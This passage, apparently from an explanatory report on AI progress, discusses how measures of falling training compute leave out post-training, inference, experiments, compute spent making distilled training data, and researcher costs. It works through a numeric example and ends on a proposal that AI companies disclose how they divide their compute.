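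A series that holds capability fixed includes those benefits but may miss some of the compute used to achieve them, because many compute estimates cover only pretraining. The informal analyst guessed that later training added less than 10% to the compute of most models up to 2025, though some, such as Grok 4, used much more. Pretraining estimates also leave out the cost of running the model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models brought about the same gain as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but with substantially higher inference costs.

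Measures of the compute needed to match an earlier model also leave out experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on tests of training methods before they commit to a large run. Kaplan likewise calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though single runs are smaller than outsiders thought. According to the Chinese report, his reasons are experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

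Suppose a company used 10²⁵ operations on experiments and 10²⁵ on its final training run. Later it uses another 10²⁵ on experiments and finds a method that matches the result with a run of 10²⁴. The usual series counts only the final run, so it shows a tenfold reduction, but the company's total fell only 1.8-fold, from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The tenfold figure is right for a competitor who can copy the published method.

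A catch-up series can also omit the compute used to make training data. If a company trains a large model with 10²⁶ operations and uses its answers to teach a small one with 10²⁴, the series includes only the 10²⁴. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, but developers often don't disclose how they made their training data. Whether to include the large model's compute depends on whether that model already exists and whether others may use it. A developer who can buy its answers has to pay for them, but not for training the model.

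AI companies also have to pay the researchers who find better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that these companies have been almost doubling their staff each year. If methods improve threefold a year while the number of researchers doubles, the improvement per researcher is less than threefold.

Outsiders cannot add up this compute from published data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how AI companies divide their compute among uses. Researchers could then compare a model's capability with all the compute used to develop it, including the final run.
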